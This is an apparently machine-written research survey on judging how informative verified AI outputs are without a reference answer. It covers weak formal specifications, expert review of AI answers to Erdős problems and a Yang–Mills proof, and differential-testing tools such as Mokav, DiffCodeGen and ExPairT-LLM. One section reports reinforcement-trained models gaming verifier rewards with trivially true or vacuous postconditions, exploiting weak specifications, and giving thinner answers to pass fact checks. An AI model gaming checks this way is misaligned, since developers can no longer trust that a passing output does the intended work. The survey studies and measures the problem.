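# Measuring how informative verified AI outputs are without a reference answer

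## What passing a check leaves open

AI systems write programs, proofs and factual answers faster than people can read them, so developers rely on automatic checks to decide which outputs to accept. A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A fact checker looks for support for each claim in an answer. These are all *checkers*, procedures that accept or reject an output. An output that passes a check has *validity* with respect to that check.

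A valid output may contain almost nothing, or it may answer a question nobody asked. *Informativeness* is how much a valid output rules out or settles about the question its user meant. The standard way to measure it is to compare the output with a *reference*, meaning a solution, specification or answer that people already trust. Often no reference exists, and open problems and new programs lack one almost by definition. A method is *reference-free* if applying it requires no reference.

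### Three postconditions for one function

Take a function that should return the largest element of a list of whole numbers, none of them negative. For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it should return 5. A *specification* is a formal statement with two parts: a precondition, which fixes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which fixes the outputs it may return. Let the precondition be that the list has at least one element, and consider three postconditions:

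1. True. (There is no condition on the result.)
2. The result is at least as large as every element of the list.
3. The result is at least as large as every element of the list, and it is itself in the list.

In a verification language such as Dafny or Verus, the programmer writes the specification next to the code, and an automatic prover tries to show that the code meets it on every permitted input. A correct program provably meets all three postconditions, so the prover would give the same verdict for each. The postconditions differ in which other programs would pass. Every program meets the first, including one that always returns 0, so it is *vacuous* and carries no information. The second allows 100 as an answer for the list above, and a program that returns the sum of the elements, here 14, always meets it. The third allows only 5.

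*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example and describes a practical drawback. When code calls a function, the prover checks that code using only the function's specification, not its body. With the second postcondition, the prover therefore cannot show in the calling code that the returned value occurs in the list, even though it always does.

What the prover establishes is usually written {P} C {Q}, which means that for every input that satisfies the precondition P and on which the program C finishes, the output satisfies the postcondition Q. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this holds for any program if Q is always true or P is always false. A more demanding precondition makes the specification as a whole weaker, because the program may do anything on the inputs that the precondition excludes.

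One statement *entails* another when the second must hold wherever the first holds, and the first is then at least as strong. The third postcondition entails the second and the second entails the first, but not the other way round. Measured against what someone intended, a specification is *too weak* if it accepts behaviour that they did not intend, and *too strong* if it rejects behaviour that they did. (It can be both, on different inputs.)

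Much of the literature uses "sound" and "complete" for these two virtues, but the words' meanings vary between papers. Huang and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits everything the program does, and complete if it admits nothing else. *VerusEval* reverses the terms, so that a sound specification accepts only correct behaviour and a complete one accepts all of it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses the same definitions as *VerusEval*. *VeriContest* (2026) appears to use one convention for preconditions and the opposite one for postconditions. The second postcondition above is therefore "sound but incomplete" in some papers and "complete but unsound" in others. The rest of this report uses *too weak* and *too strong* instead.

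### Information as what a statement rules out

The idea that a statement informs by excluding possibilities long predates automated checking. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) identified the content of a sentence with the possible states of the world that it excludes. Their running example is a census of three inhabitants, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes four combinations per person and 64 possible states. "a is a young male and b is a young female" is compatible with 4 of the states and excludes 60. "a is female" excludes 32, and a logical truth excludes none. They also held that, under any notion of information, one sentence should include all the information in another exactly when the first entails the second.

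Content in this sense is a set, but probabilities can turn it into a number. A sentence with probability *p* has a content measure of 1 − *p*, or log₂(1/*p*) bits on a logarithmic scale. If all 64 states are equally probable, the sentence about a and b scores about 0.94, or 4 bits, and "a is female" scores 0.5, or 1 bit. These measures require a fixed list of states and a probability for each, which is easy for a village of three and much harder for the possible behaviours of a program, let alone the possible answers to a question in plain English. Comparing sentences by entailment requires no probabilities, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, "a is female" and "b is young" each exclude 32 states, but neither entails the other because the states they exclude are different.

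Excluding more is not always better. A contradiction excludes every state, so on this theory it has the greatest content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true". Others have found this hard to accept, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed that only true statements should count as information. Even he keeps informativeness separate from truth. *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but a caterer would learn more from the false statement.

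Informativeness applies only to valid outputs, and the checker is supposed to establish that validity. No checker establishes in the same way that an output matches what the user meant. Carnap and Bar-Hillel set aside what the sender of a message meant to convey, which was reasonable for a theory of sentences, but someone who has to use an output also needs it to match the intended request. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. One can write a precise specification for either reading and prove a program correct against it, but the proof is worthless to a user who meant the other. In mathematics, experts who reviewed AI answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős similarly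 found correct proofs that did not address the intended problem.

Lahiri concludes that specifications have no oracle (independent source of right verdicts) other than the user. That seems correct to me in principle, but it does not mean users can reliably judge a specification by eye.

GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade repeats. An automated test then showed that an empty result always satisfies it. Replacing "only if" with "exactly when" fixed this by requiring the result to contain every common element.

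### What happens when validity is the reward

Training can make weak outputs more common. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many candidate outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts the output. If one specification entails another, every program that meets the first also meets the second. Weakening a specification can therefore turn a failure into a pass but, quirks of automatic provers aside, can never turn a pass into a failure. All passes earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor stronger specifications.

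Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, gave models Dafny programs without specifications and trained them to add specifications that the verifier would accept. Some of the resulting postconditions were trivially true, such as 500 ≤ 5000, "abc" = "abc", or a condition followed by "or true". Others were weak. For a program that finds a princess on an *n* by *n* grid, the model's postcondition required only that both coordinates lie between −1 and *n* − 1, and did not mention the princess.

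Their remedy was an additional "subset reward" for specifications at least as strong as a ground-truth one. The Dafny verifier has to prove two implications:

- ground-truth precondition ⇒ generated precondition
- ground-truth precondition ⇒ (generated postcondition ⇒ ground-truth postcondition)

The first ensures that the new specification covers at least the same inputs, and the second ensures that it allows no additional outputs for those inputs. Ordinary verification still catches specifications that are too strong for the program to meet. Yan and colleagues obtained the following rates on 512 held-out programs for two of their model sizes (in billions of parameters).

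| Model | Training | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Supervised examples only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| 3B | Plus verifier reward | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3B | Plus verifier and subset reward | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14B | Supervised examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Plus verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B | Plus verifier and subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

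With the verifier reward alone, the larger model gained about 30 points in acceptance and 3 in strength. More than half of its specifications passed the verifier without provably matching the ground truth. The subset reward lowered acceptance somewhat but raised strength a lot. A gain in the last column is expected, though, because that column measures what this reward trains for.

The remedy requires a ground-truth specification for every training program, which is missing in the cases of interest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They reply that the reference is only a floor, and that a better specification could in principle become the next one. Their trained model, for example, handled grids with no princess, a case the ground truth had excluded. This is a fair point, but someone still has to supply the first floor. In *Re:Form*, another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,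 supplied it and the Dafny verifier vetted it, so calling it "ground truth" is generous.

Models can also exploit weak specifications that they did not write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs that meet given specifications. The model's verifier-based score on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the rise came from weak postconditions and from helper functions that gave the solution away. After Tan filtered out such tasks, a comparable run ended at 9.7%. Newer training set-ups still need similar safeguards. For instance, the reward in *AuXSpec* (2026) includes a judge that identifies tautological specifications and a rule that ignores tests that never call the output.

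The same problem arises outside formal languages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded language models for long-form answers in which every claim had support. On a benchmark of questions about a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers from one model rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. The number of supported claims fell too. The accuracy of individual claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, which works out at roughly 12 supported claims per answer before training and 6 after. This happened even though the reward included a small penalty for thin answers. Under the scoring rule, an answer with no claims counts as correct.

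Rewarding a model for stating more facts does not solve the problem either. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only factual precision raised it by 24.7 percentage points, yet the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for detail increased both precision and detail further, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. These statements excluded more possibilities, but not the ones the question was about. Rewarding precision and relevance instead brought the win rate to 54.4%.

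### Working without a reference

Four strategies remain when there is no reference answer. Evaluators can produce several candidates independently and look for disagreements, since at most one of two conflicting answers to the same precise question can be right. They can search for counterexamples, such as negative tests, which pair an input with a wrong output that a good specification should reject. They can order outputs by entailment, which separates stronger from weaker ones even if nobody knows the ideal output. Or people can *audit* a sample of accepted outputs, checking each by hand against the intended meaning.

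Any of these methods can still depend on a reference without anyone noticing. Huang and colleagues need no trusted specification to build their negative tests, but they do need a working program, and they treat its outputs as correct. Their score therefore reflects how closely a specification fits the code, and a faithful specification of a faulty program would score well. A method may also run without a reference when the only experiment supporting it used a benchmark with a trusted answer for every task. The result may then not carry over to a domain without trusted answers. For each method, we therefore need to ask both what it requires and what the experimenters used to score it.

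## Expert review of AI answers to Erdős problems

Having experts read a valid answer is the most direct way to find out whether it addresses the question. Google DeepMind organised such a review in December 2025, using open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these problems on a public website. Where Erdős was ambiguous, Bloom works out the most sensible version, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. On the site, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched for a published solution and found none.

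### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia is a DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model. It writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in checker is an AI that reads prose. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia for a week on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. The checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

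A team of mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the relevant field, then filtered the 212 answers. The team accepted some noise in its judgments to reduce the number quickly. This left 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists, who consulted outside experts when an answer was right but might not be new.

In the final count, 137 answers were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. The graders left 12 undecided, some because the question was open-ended. Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the problem Erdős meant. Feng and colleagues call the other 50 "mathematically vacuous", a term they use loosely for correct answers to a reading that missed the point of the problem and often made it trivial. Since the specialists received only 27 candidates, the quicker first reading must have removed at least 36 of these 50, which suggests that many of the misreadings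 were easy to spot.

These figures come from one set-up and may not apply to others. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous notation or definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, which confused, for example, strong and weak completeness. A fuller prompt might have prevented some of the 50 misreadings. The team also did not have time to grade the other 488 answers, so we do not know how many good ones the AI checker rejected.

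The graders had no formal test for what Erdős "intended". They relied on the site's conventions, his papers and specialists' knowledge. Aletheia gave a correct, nontrivial answer to problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs, and the site's wording matched a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, although he had stated it correctly in two others. Sometimes a community decides what the intended problem was. When AI tools solved problem 728, the mathematician Tao described the result as a solution in the spirit of the problem "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community".

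Experts can also disagree about whether a proof in prose is valid. Of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They debated the point without reaching agreement, and the paper prints an answer from a different run instead. The study had no answer key to score the graders against, so it cannot give an error rate for its figure of 13.

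Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 answers by what they added to the literature:

| Category | Meaning | Problem numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | First known correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | First known solution to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia found a proof, and people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
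| Literature identification | Aletheia found that a published solution existed | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The 700 problems therefore yielded four new results, and the team's experts thought that none would merit a research paper on its own. The count was once nine, but it fell as people found earlier solutions. For instance, problem 1089 had been answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had answered Erdős's question. A rediscovered proof settles a question just as well as a new one, so novelty is a separate matter from informativeness.

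### Problem 124

Problem 124 shows how a machine-checked proof can be correct and still leave the harder question unanswered. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases, and a list of the powers of each base. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the lists begin 1, 3, 9 and 1, 4, 16 and 1, 7, 49. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once, if the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

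Erdős published two versions of this question. The harder one, from a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, leaves out the 1 at the start of each list. The version above, which keeps the 1s, comes from two problem collections he published alone in 1997.

Keeping the 1s makes the problem easy because a known result, Brown's criterion, applies to the merged and sorted lists. It says that if the smallest entry is 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For any entry *x*, the powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so summing over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, and *x* satisfies the criterion. Without the 1s, each base contributes 1 less to the sum, and this argument no longer works.

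In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alexeev posted the result on Bloom's site. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him as believing, correctly, that it was a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page".

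Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on a Lean discussion forum on 30 November, in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Within 41 minutes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked for someone familiar with Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. Bloom replied about two and a half hours later that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place, but that the proof did not appear to address the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997. As weak evidence against this, he noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which may therefore have been overlooked.

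Terence Tao likewise attributed the easy solution to a missing hypothesis, and said nobody had noticed the omission until Alexeev ran Aristotle. Few people had looked at the problem, and Bloom said he had written it up without trying to solve it. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on the Xena blog that December, Alexeev described how progress had sped up as Bloom's site introduced people to problems they had never heard of and could solve.

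Lean could not have caught the mismatch, because its only inputs are a formal statement and a proof. Both versions of problem 124 are meaningful, and the easy one is true, so its proof could pass Lean's check. Reviewing the translation into Lean would not have exposed the mismatch either, because the formal statement covered the wording on the site, and that wording came from Erdős's own papers. Catching the mismatch required knowing about the 1996 version.

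Buzzard remarked that the proof was very short for an open problem. Another participant, James Hanson, replied that nobody can rule out a short, elementary proof even of Fermat's Last Theorem. So a surprisingly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement, but does not show that the statement is wrong.

### Fixing the statements in advance

One response is to have an expert approve the formal statements before any AI system attempts them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) did this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, for a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. For 50 of them, the benchmark uses Lean statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. If the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed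 each translation for faithfulness. Where Erdős's wording could be read as several questions, Bloom chose the one closest to its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

A program called Comparator then accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the approved statement, or its negation, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. This prevents a model from getting credit for an easier theorem that resembles the conjecture. Comparator cannot correct a mistake that Bloom missed. For the 50 library statements, the benchmark also relies on the volunteers who wrote them.

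Earlier work shows why such vetting is needed. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), a DeepMind agent attempted the 353 Erdős statements then in the same library and resolved nine, all with proofs that Lean accepted. Adamczewski and Bloom traced these nine to seven problems and counted only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. In another, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The other two remained open because the agent had settled only some of the parts or a variant.

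In Epoch AI's own runs, with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of them as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone.

Even a well-chosen theorem statement can omit information that its proof contains. In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which deleting a few edges makes any finite piece two-colourable. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with the size of the piece. GPT-6 Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours suffice. The Lean theorem establishes only that some such growth rate exists. Bloom read the argument and found that it appears to give a specific rate, about log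 *n* / log log *n* deletions for a piece with *n* points.

### Deciding what the Yang–Mills proof establishes

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that a model had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of a Millennium Prize problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the problem asks for a rigorous mathematical construction. After the proof, the Nobel laureate David Gross assembled an expert committee at OpenAI's invitation with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026).

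The submission included about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page proof in prose. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose version. The committee focused on whether the definitions and the theorem in the Lean code matched the standard ones, and on 10 November it said it was satisfied.

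On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but that it was harder to determine whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

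This kind of weakness is easy to introduce. According to the notes to a separate public project, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the project's statement of Yang–Mills existence. Until September 2026, nothing could satisfy that statement because its definitions contained a contradiction.

After the committee's verdict, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that Jaffe and Witten's official problem description excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a sequence of approximations has some limit without also establishing important properties of that limit. Woit does not dispute the Lean proof, but he disputes what OpenAI's theorem settles because he holds that it shows only weak existence. Jaffe sat on the committee, so having an author of the problem description among the reviewers did not prevent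 a dispute over its meaning.

### Expert time

Reviewing answers one by one takes a lot of expert time. The Aletheia paper credits 18 people with mathematical contributions, which is more than the number of answers that addressed the intended problem. The slowest step was searching the literature and working out what each problem meant. In the latest round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, thirty referees graded 39 proofs in prose, with two or three assigned to each. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system. The Yang–Mills committee took 15 days from OpenAI's announcement to approve a single theorem.

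Reviewing questions takes less expert time than reviewing answers when each question will get many answers. Once Bloom had approved 68 statements, Epoch AI could grade 340 attempts by five models without asking him again. But this works only where someone can write the question formally. For prose answers, reviewers can grade only a sample, and its size determines how much they can conclude about the rest.

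Expert review requires neither a trusted answer nor a formal specification, so it can work in almost any domain where somebody knows the purpose of the question. It can also reveal that the question itself needs changing. The Aletheia team planned to propose new wording for the problems behind its 50 misdirected answers, and the Yang–Mills committee replaced a weak test with stronger ones. An automatic check, by contrast, applies the criterion it is given, whether that is a specification, a test suite or another program's output.

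## Searching for inputs on which independent programs disagree

When a checker accepts two programs for the same task, an input on which they return different outputs is called a *distinguishing input*. Passing the checker therefore does not determine the correct output for that input. Finding one requires running both programs but not knowing the correct output.

For example, the second postcondition in the opening section accepted both a program that returns the largest element of a list and one that returns the sum. The list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] distinguishes the two programs, but [7] does not, because both return 7.

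A distinguishing input means that either at least one of the programs is wrong or the task permits both outputs. Running the programs cannot show which is true, but it replaces a general doubt about the checker with a specific question about one input. For example, a user who asked for a program to remove duplicates can probably say which of two results they wanted for a particular list, even if they could not judge a formal specification of the task.

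### Measuring discrimination

We can define a checker's *discrimination* as the share of behaviourally different pairs of candidates that it separates, by accepting one program and rejecting the other. Say a model writes six candidates, and running them on many inputs sorts them into three behaviour classes. Three candidates behave alike, another two behave alike, and the sixth differs from all the others. Six programs make 15 pairs. Four of these pairs lie within a class, which leaves 11 that differ:

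3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 11

A checker that accepts the first two classes and rejects the sixth program separates that program from each of the other five. It misses the six pairs that combine a program from the class of three with one from the class of two, so its discrimination is 5/11, or about 45%.

A checker that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. A checker that accepts *a* of *n* candidates, and gives the same verdict to programs that behave identically, separates *a*(*n* − *a*) pairs, so the score is highest when it accepts about half the candidates. *CoCoEvo* (2025), which describes a system that evolves programs and tests together, similarly treats a test as more discriminating the closer its pass rate is to one half. No accept-or-reject checker can separate all 11 pairs in the example, because it cannot separate two programs that it rejects. It can separate at most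 9, by accepting only the class of three.

The score does not depend on which programs are correct. If the class of three is right, the checker above accepts two faulty programs. If the sixth program is right, the checker rejects the only correct candidate and accepts five faulty ones. It scores 5/11 in both cases. *ACES* (2026) defines a test's discriminative power as the pass rate of correct programs minus the pass rate of incorrect ones. The checker's discriminative power is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 in the first case and 0 − 1 = −1 in the second. Discriminative power is more useful to know than the score, but calculating it directly requires labels for which programs are correct.

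Discrimination also depends on the candidates. Without the sixth program, the same checker would separate none of the six remaining differing pairs and would score 0. Two checkers' scores are therefore comparable only if both were run on the same candidates.

### Asking a model for distinguishing inputs

Developers of compilers and databases have long used differential testing, which means running several implementations on the same inputs and looking for differences. Inputs that reveal a difference are hard to find, since random ones tend to exercise only the common cases. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to search for them.

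Mokav gives the model both programs and an example input on which they agree. The model proposes ten new inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on them. If the programs agree on all ten, Mokav gives the model their outputs and shows where their internal variables differed, and the model tries again, for up to ten rounds. In one pair, both programs took four numbers and checked whether three of them could be the sides of a triangle. The programs agreed on 4, 2, 1, 3, but Mokav found that on 5, 2, 1, 3 one printed "SEGMENT" and the other "SIGMENT".

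Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from the contest site Codeforces. Each pair was a programmer's last wrong submission and first accepted one, so the two were certain to differ. Using GPT-3.5, Mokav found a distinguishing input for 81.7% of the pairs. A simpler prompting method found one for 37.3%, and Pynguin, a conventional test generator, for 4.9%. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o raised Mokav's figure to 85.5%.

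Another tool from 2024, LLMCodeChoice, used distinguishing inputs to choose between programs. It ran the candidates on each input and asked a model which output best fitted the task description. Its developers called this oracle-guided selection. The method also exposed ambiguous task descriptions and some faulty reference solutions in the benchmarks. Two more recent systems, DiffCodeGen and ExPairT-LLM, also use disagreements to select a program, but they resolve them differently.

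### DiffCodeGen: going with the majority

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, built DiffCodeGen for users who have a task description but no tests. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes 18 candidate programs from the same description.
2. DiffCodeGen picks one candidate and fuzzes it for a minute. Coverage-guided fuzzing runs a program on automatically altered inputs and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code.
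3. It runs all 18 candidates on the inputs it kept.
4. It calculates a distance for each pair of candidates, which is the share of inputs on which their results differ. Two programs that differ on 5 of 100 inputs are 0.05 apart.
5. It groups the candidates into two clusters by distance and returns the most central program of the larger cluster.

He and colleagues call the fuzzed candidate the "reference solution", but nobody has established that it is correct, so it is not a reference in this report's sense. The method also does not need a model to judge the outputs. Its central assumption is that the larger cluster is more likely to be right.

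The method's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, was the share of tasks for which it returned a correct program. The alternatives were a single answer with no selection; majority voting, which picks the program that agrees best with model-written tests; and SkyCoder, which compares candidates in pairs on inputs that a model devises.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini |
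|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 29.4% | 44.8% | 47.4% | 40.9% |
| Majority voting | 37.5% | 50.8% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| SkyCoder | 35.6% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| DiffCodeGen | 38.9% | 47.9% | 54.0% | 54.4% |

DiffCodeGen did best in three of these four columns and was much faster. With GPT-4o mini, a full run took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for SkyCoder. GPT-5 nano, a stronger model, had less room to improve and rose from 88.5% to 91.2%.

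Whether the clustering matters is less clear. When He and colleagues skipped it and returned the most central of all 18 programs, GPT-4.1 nano scored 53.4% instead of 54.4%. Repeated runs on a later version of the benchmark varied by up to 0.9 points, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a typical program.

A typical program can still be wrong in rare cases. DiffCodeGen's distance weights all inputs equally, so a program that fails on one input in 200 is only 0.005 away from a correct one and will probably land in the same cluster. For measuring informativeness, that one input may be the most valuable result of the run, because it identifies something nobody has settled, but the averaging hides it. The size of the larger cluster roughly indicates how much the candidates agree. It held at least 90% of the candidates on 293 of 511 tasks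 and less than 60% on 22.

### ExPairT-LLM: asking a model to decide

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) has a model settle each disagreement and then looks for another. In its example, four candidate programs are supposed to return the length of a string. On "Banana", two return 6, one returns 5 and one returns 4.

ExPairT-LLM first groups the candidates by output. For every pair of groups, it asks a model which output fits the task better, and it keeps the group with the most wins. Here the winning group returned 6. It contains a correct program and one that always returns 6, which was kept only because "Banana" has six letters.

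The system then compares the first program in the winning group with each of the others. It asks the model whether the two are equivalent and, if not, for an input on which their outputs differ. The model might suggest "Apple", which ExPairT-LLM then runs through both programs to confirm the difference, getting outputs of 5 and 6. It regroups the programs by their outputs on the new input and holds another tournament. When the model finds no more inputs that separate the programs, the system returns the first program in the group.

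In the main experiment, each task had 25 candidates, GPT-4o wrote five starting inputs, and OpenAI's o1-mini answered the questions. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen compared the system with CodeT and B4, which both select programs by how they fare on model-written tests. These are the success rates for candidates from the older model Codex on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | First program the model returns | CodeT | B4 | ExPairT-LLM |
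|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 38.7% | 74.1% | 80.5% | 91.3% |
| MBPP | 54.6% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| APPS | 25.8% | 50.2% | 54.3% | 81.4% |

Across all the models and benchmarks in this comparison, ExPairT-LLM beat B4 by an average of 13.0 points and CodeT by 16.6. These rates exclude tasks on which every candidate was correct or none was, so they measure how well a method selects when its choice affects the result, and they would differ in ordinary use. B4 and CodeT used ready-made tests from B4's code repository, while ExPairT-LLM could query o1-mini, so some of its advantage may come from having a stronger judge.

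Two further experiments on HumanEval tested parts of the system separately. The success rate fell by 7.7 points without the search for splitting inputs, and by 24.6 points when the system chose the largest group instead of holding a tournament. So on these tasks, deciding which group was right mattered more than finding additional disagreements, though the five starting inputs had already exposed many disagreements. The second result also casts doubt on DiffCodeGen's reliance on the majority, at least for candidates from weak models.

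ExPairT-LLM provably returns a correct program if one of the candidates is correct and the model answers every question correctly. In practice, o1-mini chose the right output in 87% of comparisons for programs by CodeLlama and 96% for programs by DeepSeek-Coder. It was worse at finding inputs on which a correct and an incorrect program disagree, succeeding for 72% and 61% of pairs, respectively.

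Repeated attempts should make a split more likely. If the first program in the winning group is correct, the group contains *d* incorrect ones, and the model splits each of them from the first independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least one split is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*. With *p* = 0.61, that is 61% for one incorrect program and 99% for five. Independence is doubtful, because all five may fail on the same rare input, and a model that misses it once will probably miss it again.

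### Exposing a fault and stating the right output

Neither system needs to work out a correct output from scratch, because the candidate programs supply outputs to choose from. Writing an ordinary test does require this, since the test pairs an input with an expected output. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model finds an input that would expose a fault but gets the expected output wrong.

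Models received 142 contest problems in plain English and were asked to write five complete tests for each, consisting of an input and its expected output. Each problem also came with 5 to 8 reference programs and a set of programs known to be faulty, all hidden from the models. A faulty program counted as *exposable* if, for at least one of the model's inputs, it failed to produce the output the reference programs agreed on. It counted as *caught* only if the model had also stated that output correctly.

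| Model | Tests with a correct output | Faulty programs exposable | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| Trained for correct tests (50 steps) | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| Trained for correct tests and fault detection (50 steps) | 40.7% | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| Trained for correct tests and fault detection (75 steps) | 42.5% | 25.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, via a third-party service | 76.2% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

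The untrained Qwen model missed about half of its chances to expose faulty programs because its expected outputs were wrong. Training it for correctness raised the share of correct tests by 18 points but lowered the share of faulty programs that its inputs could expose, because the model switched to less revealing inputs. Training similarly made the fact-checked answers in the opening section more accurate but less informative.

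Rewarding fault detection led the model to produce revealing inputs again, but it often could not work out the right outputs for them. After 50 steps of this training, it produced 27 inputs that would each expose more than half of the faulty programs for their problem, but stated the right output for only three. To check whether the training had damaged the model's ability to work out outputs, Liang and colleagues had differently trained versions answer the same inputs. Most of the difference in accuracy came from the choice of harder inputs.

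The strongest model in the table has nearly closed this gap, catching about 96% of the faulty programs that its inputs could expose. But those inputs could expose only 40% of all the faulty programs, so finding inputs that expose faults had become the main limitation.

Searching for inputs on which candidate programs disagree doesn't require expected outputs, which may be wrong. If a model finds such an input, it is useful even if the model can't work out the correct output. Someone must eventually choose between the candidates' outputs, but choosing from a short list is probably easier than working out the answer. The study still used reference programs to compute its scores, and it excluded problems with several right answers.

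### Which inputs count

A disagreement matters only if the task allows the input. The specification for finding the largest element of a list excludes the empty list, so it is irrelevant if one program returns 0 there and another crashes. One pair of programs in Mokav's benchmark differed in a single line. Both divided *n* by *k*, dropped the fraction and checked whether the result was odd, but one used floating-point division and the other used whole-number division. When *n* is −1 and *k* is 2, Python gives 0 by the first method and −1 by the second, so the programs disagree. This disagreement is irrelevant if the task allows only positive numbers.

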